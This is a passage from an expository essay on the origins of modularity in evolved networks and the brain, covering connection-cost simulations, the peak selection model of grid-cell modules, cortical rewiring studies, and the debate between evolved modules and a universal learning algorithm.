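The simulations supported this reasoning. Alternating goals produced modular circuits that adapted to each switch within a few generations, while a fixed goal produced non-modular circuits that adapted slowly. In 2007 Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon found that changing goals could also help a random population reach a given goal in fewer generations, with the largest gains on the hardest goals. Changing the goal can move a population away from a mediocre solution that no single mutation improves.

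This argument resembles the learnability explanation, with evolution in place of the individual learner. Agarwala and colleagues' theorems are about SGD, so they don't count against it. Selection acts on one overall score per individual, so a mutation that improves one sub-goal and damages another may die out. In a modular circuit, fewer mutations have such side effects.

It is less clear how often this happens in nature. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, note that nobody knows how many environments change in modular ways, or whether they change often enough to produce the effect. They cite one encouraging result, that bacteria from more changeable environments have more modular metabolic networks. The benefit is also indirect, because a modular animal gains nothing from being adaptable until its environment changes.

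The simulated effect may be fragile too. At least one later attempt to replicate the 2005 result appears to have failed. Clune and colleagues did reproduce the effect in their own simulations, but it weakened when the environment changed slowly.

### Selection for fewer connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether modules could evolve in an unchanging environment if selection penalised connections. Their networks received patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to indicate whether both sides contained one. The networks had at most 106 connections, and evolution set all their weights.

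The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. They selected for correct answers alone in 50 runs, and for both correct answers and low connection cost in another 50. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it counted in only about a quarter of the comparisons between networks. The modularity score Q compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected in a random network.

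| Median result, unless stated | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers began with networks that had already mastered one question and switched them to the other.

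Modularity did not conflict with performance in this task. A separate search found many different combinations of cost and modularity among networks that performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not push populations towards modules. Adding a cost did, because the perfect networks with the lowest cost were highly modular.

Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did shuffling the input positions so that the left and right pixels were no longer on opposite sides. Length was therefore not essential, unlike in the length-based accounts in the previous section, which depend on the inputs or outputs for different tasks being far apart.

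A higher modularity score (Q) does not always mean that a network has divided its task. Connection costs also raised Q on a problem with no natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. Separation of left from right inputs is better evidence of such a division, but it did not appear in 44% of the runs with a connection cost. The networks might also have adapted faster partly because they had fewer connections to get right. The same doubt applies to Ellefsen and colleagues' later work on forgetting.

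Modules that arise as a by-product of selection for less wiring could still become useful. Selection for adaptability can't begin until a population is modular enough to adapt faster, and Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs supply this initial modularity. Combining connection costs with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues confirmed that connection costs favour modules and found that these costs also favour hierarchy, in which smaller parts combine into larger ones.

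The way mutations work may also matter. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply it by a random number. If a connection has a strength of 0.01, adding up to 0.1 can make it ten times stronger, while multiplying it by something between 0.8 and 1.2 leaves it between 0.008 and 0.012. Multiplication therefore tends to keep weak connections weak, and it produced modules when the goal had separable parts, even without a connection cost. In the retina simulations, Clune and colleagues made removing connections ten times as likely as adding them, but the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

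### Peak selection

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, as the genomes in these simulations could. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store about 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit. Evolution therefore has to act mainly on rules for how the brain grows, and an account of inherited modules has to explain how simple rules could produce sharp divisions.

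Biologists have two classic explanations for how patterns form during development. In insect embryos, the concentration of a chemical falls smoothly from one end of the egg to the other, and genes switch on or off at particular concentrations. This produces distinct body segments, but each boundary needs its own genetic switch. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed instead that local competition could create patterns without a plan. Such competition explains repeating features such as a cheetah's spots, but it doesn't by itself produce a few large regions with different properties.

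In *Nature* in February 2025, Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete combined the two ideas in a model they call peak selection. Their main example is grid cells, which fall into modules. The cells in each module fire at places about the same distance apart. This spacing jumps from one module to the next, although the known properties of the cells change gradually along the entorhinal cortex.

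The model works as follows:

1. Neighbouring neurons excite and inhibit one another, so an even sheet of activity breaks up into regularly spaced bumps. Many spacings are possible, and the one that grows fastest takes over.
2. One type of interaction has a range that changes smoothly along the tissue. On its own, it would produce a spacing that also changes smoothly.
3. Another type has the same range everywhere. It gives a few particular spacings an advantage over all those in between. These are the "peaks".
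4. At each point in the tissue, the peak closest to the spacing favoured by the gradient wins.
5. Further along the tissue, the gradient favours a different spacing, but the same peak keeps winning until the next one overtakes it. The spacing then jumps.

A simplified calculation shows the jump. Let k be the number of bumps per unit of length, and let p be the number that the gradient favours at some point. Suppose a pattern's growth score is

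bonus − (k − p)²,

where the bonus from the fixed interaction is 1 if k is a whole number and 0 otherwise.

| p | Score for k = 2 | Score for k = 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3 |

A pattern with k = p would match the gradient exactly, but it would score 0 unless p were a whole number. The winning pattern therefore changes abruptly even though p rises in small steps, and nothing in the tissue marks the boundary in advance. If p runs from 2 to 4, the tissue forms three modules whatever its length, because stretching the tissue also stretches the modules. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* notes that mouse and human brains could therefore use the same rules at different sizes. The model also produces clusters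 of species with sharp borders in landscapes where the climate changes gradually.

### Testing the model on grid cells

Peak selection predicts that researchers may find "no gene or intrinsic cell property that jumps" at the border between two modules, Khona told MIT News. A gene that switched on exactly at the border would support the older account, in which each boundary has its own switch.

The model also predicts the ratios between spacings. Two and three bumps per unit of length give spacings of 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of 3/2, and the next ratios are 4/3 and 5/4. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, also obtained discrete modules from a smooth gradient, using a gradient in the distance over which neurons inhibit one another, together with excitatory links along the tissue. But in their model the ratio between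 successive modules is constant. They put the observed average ratio between 1.4 and 1.7, but an average can't distinguish well between a constant ratio and a falling one, so the sequence of ratios is a better test. In an earlier talk, Chandra reported that peak selection fits the existing data better than other models.

The anatomy fits the peak selection model less well. *How does the modular organization of entorhinal grid cells develop?* describes recordings in which cells from different modules overlapped considerably along the tissue, whereas the simplest version of the model would put each module in its own stretch. To explain the overlap, the model must let neighbouring cells join different modules or let cells mix after the modules have formed.

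Learning could produce grid modules too. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained networks to represent space without labelled answers, and several grid modules appeared. The timing of development can help distinguish these accounts. Grid cells show rudimentary spatial tuning almost as soon as rat pups begin to explore, at two to three weeks of age. According to *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026), their joint activity has its characteristic structure, shaped like the surface of a doughnut, even earlier. Young animals therefore probably don't acquire this structure by exploring. The finding doesn't show that peak selection creates the structure, or that the division into several modules appears equally early.

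There is some evidence that local competition also organises the cortex. University of Minnesota Medical School's *U of M research team demonstrates cortex's self-organizing abilities in neural development* (2024) describes experiments in which immature cortex turned unorganised input into highly organised activity, apparently without help from elsewhere in the brain. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the results fit a decades-old theory that neurons activate their close neighbours and suppress those further away.

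Grid modules all do the same kind of job at different scales, whereas face recognition and language are different jobs. Peak selection can explain how a sheet of similar cells might acquire sharp borders before birth, but not why the tissue on one side of a border comes to recognise faces.

### What experience changes in the cortex

The clearest sign that something inherited guides specialisation is that regions such as the fusiform face area are in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) cites findings that modules in the fetal brain already line up with later areas for vision, movement and language. But a consistent location doesn't require an innate function. Most literate people have a patch of visual cortex, also in a consistent place, that responds to written words, although writing is far too recent for natural selection to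 have built a reading module. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and co-workers scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. The connections at five predicted where each child's word area would appear. In this case, these earlier connections guided where the area formed, and it acquired its function through learning.

Surgery on newborn ferrets shows how much a brain region's function can depend on its input. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur redirected fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells tuned to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like that of the visual cortex but less orderly. In a companion study, researchers trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one place for a light and another for a sound, showing the lights only to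 the normal hemisphere. When a light later reached only the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets mostly went to the place for lights.

So auditory cortex can learn to support vision, at least crudely. The less orderly map suggests that some of its original organisation remained. Auditory and visual cortex are both sensory areas that receive input through similar relays, so the experiment doesn't show that any area of cortex could learn any function.

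Blind people provide a natural version of this experiment. Some navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and in 2011 Lore Thaler and co-workers found that the echoes activated cortex normally used for vision. That year, Marina Bedny and co-workers reported that the visual cortex of people blind from birth responded to spoken sentences. This is stronger evidence of flexibility than the ferret result, because understanding a sentence is quite unlike detecting edges.

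The findings on faces are harder to reconcile, because seeing faces appears to be necessary for face-selective areas to develop in monkeys but not in people. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and co-workers reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop these areas, although they developed areas for other categories. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and co-workers reported that when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces and objects, the faces produced a selective response close to where sighted people have the fusiform face area.

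One possible explanation is that a face area needs experience of faces, but that any sense can provide it. The blind volunteers had spent their lives among people and could have touched faces, while the monkeys could see but had no faces to look at. Long-range connections could determine where the area forms in both cases. Humans and monkeys may also differ. Neither study disturbed the region to test whether it was needed for recognising faces.

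### Three readings of the evidence

Nativists, who hold that much of the mind's specialised structure is innate, can point to a boy described by Martha Farah and co-workers in 2000. He suffered brain damage at one day old, and at 16 he was still profoundly unable to recognise faces, while his recognition of objects was much less impaired. If all visual cortex had started out equally able to learn faces, healthy tissue should have taken over by then. This single case is better evidence for innate constraints than the consistent location of the face area, because it shows a limit on what other tissue could learn. The evidence would be stronger if other functions were equally hard to relocate, but children who suffer large left-hemisphere injuries around birth commonly develop good language using the right hemisphere.

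Neuroconstructivists hold that modules result mainly from development. On this view, which the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith did much to establish, regions start with small differences in their cells, timing and connections. These differences make a region somewhat better suited to certain inputs, so it handles more of them, and experience gradually makes it a specialist. In the branched image networks described earlier, a built-in suitability for edges similarly made it predictable which branch would take over the angle task.

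Karmiloff-Smith also warned against treating a child with a genetic disorder as a normal brain with one module missing. People with Williams syndrome, for example, can score close to normal on face-recognition tests, but they seem to rely more on individual features and less on the arrangement of the whole face than most people do. A near-normal score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have an intact face module.

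This account explains the reading area very well, and it fits the results from both the ferrets and the monkeys. But unless researchers specify the initial differences in advance, it can fit almost any mixture of consistency and change. Saygin and co-workers' study is valuable partly because they measured the connections before testing the prediction.

Defenders of a general cortical learning algorithm go further and argue that the whole cortex runs roughly the same procedure, with its input determining what each part learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this idea "cortical uniformity" and says it is popular in neuroscience. Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes the hypothesis as a neocortex made of general-purpose data-processing modules. "Module" here means one of many similar units that could each do almost any job, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning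 in this debate.

### Evolved modules or a universal learner?

People concerned with AI have debated this question on online forums, partly because the answer affects how they expect human-like AI to work. In 2015 Jacob Cannell contrasted two hypotheses in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. According to "evolved modularity", which he associates with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the genome supplies many specialised algorithms for problems such as choosing a mate or recognising faces. According to the "universal learning" hypothesis, the genome supplies a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest.

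Cannell favours universal learning. He cites the rewired ferrets, the blind echolocators and the success of deep learning, in which simple general procedures learn to see and to recognise speech. He also argues that a genome has limited room, so evolution should find a compact learning procedure more easily than a large collection of finished algorithms.

The genome's limited capacity is a stronger argument against innate detail than against innate divisions. One widely used map divides each hemisphere of the human cortex into 180 areas. Recording whether each area sends fibres to every other area would take about 180 × 180 = 32,400 bits, or roughly 4 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the genome's capacity. The genome could therefore easily encode which areas exist and how they connect, even if it had no room for the knowledge stored in them.

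Critics of the universal learning hypothesis replied that specialised regions are in the same places in different people. When networks are trained from different random starting weights, the same function usually develops in different units, so a purely general learner should produce a different layout in every brain. Critics also pointed out that a foal can walk within hours of birth. Defenders answered that innate circuits in the brainstem could account for the foal, and that the layout could depend on where inputs arrive, since the primary visual cortex is where signals from the eyes arrive. This explains the sensory areas well, but faces and objects share an input, so the face area would need more specific connections, like the connections that predicted where the reading area would be.

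The physicist and AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, that over 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". He means that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum start out producing signals no more useful than chance, as a network with random weights does. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and supply innate behaviours and drives.

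Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of inherited structure. Byrnes allows for innate learning rules, wiring between regions, and learning rates that vary by region. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch under his definition, although he thinks the cortex is much more uniform than that. One of his arguments for uniformity is that six-layered and three-layered cortex blend gradually into each other. He reasons that intermediate forms of one adjustable algorithm can all work, whereas a halfway point between two unrelated algorithms would probably be useless.

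Newborns could provide a direct test, since any useful behaviour the cortex produces before it has learned anything would count against the hypothesis. Byrnes cites researchers who believe that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But such tests are hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, learning may begin in the womb, and it is difficult to tell whether the cortex or the brainstem produced a given movement. The boy who never learned to recognise faces challenges the idea that the cortex is fully uniform, but not the idea that it learns from scratch, because the tissue he lost might have had connections that no other region could replace.

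Byrnes has also pointed out that whether modules evolved is a separate question from whether the adult brain is modular. If the genome builds one large learning algorithm, the model it learns may or may not be modular, just as some of the artificial networks in earlier sections developed specialised parts and others did not. Evidence that an adult's face area has one main job therefore doesn't show that the job was innate, and the cortex could learn from scratch and still develop specialised parts.
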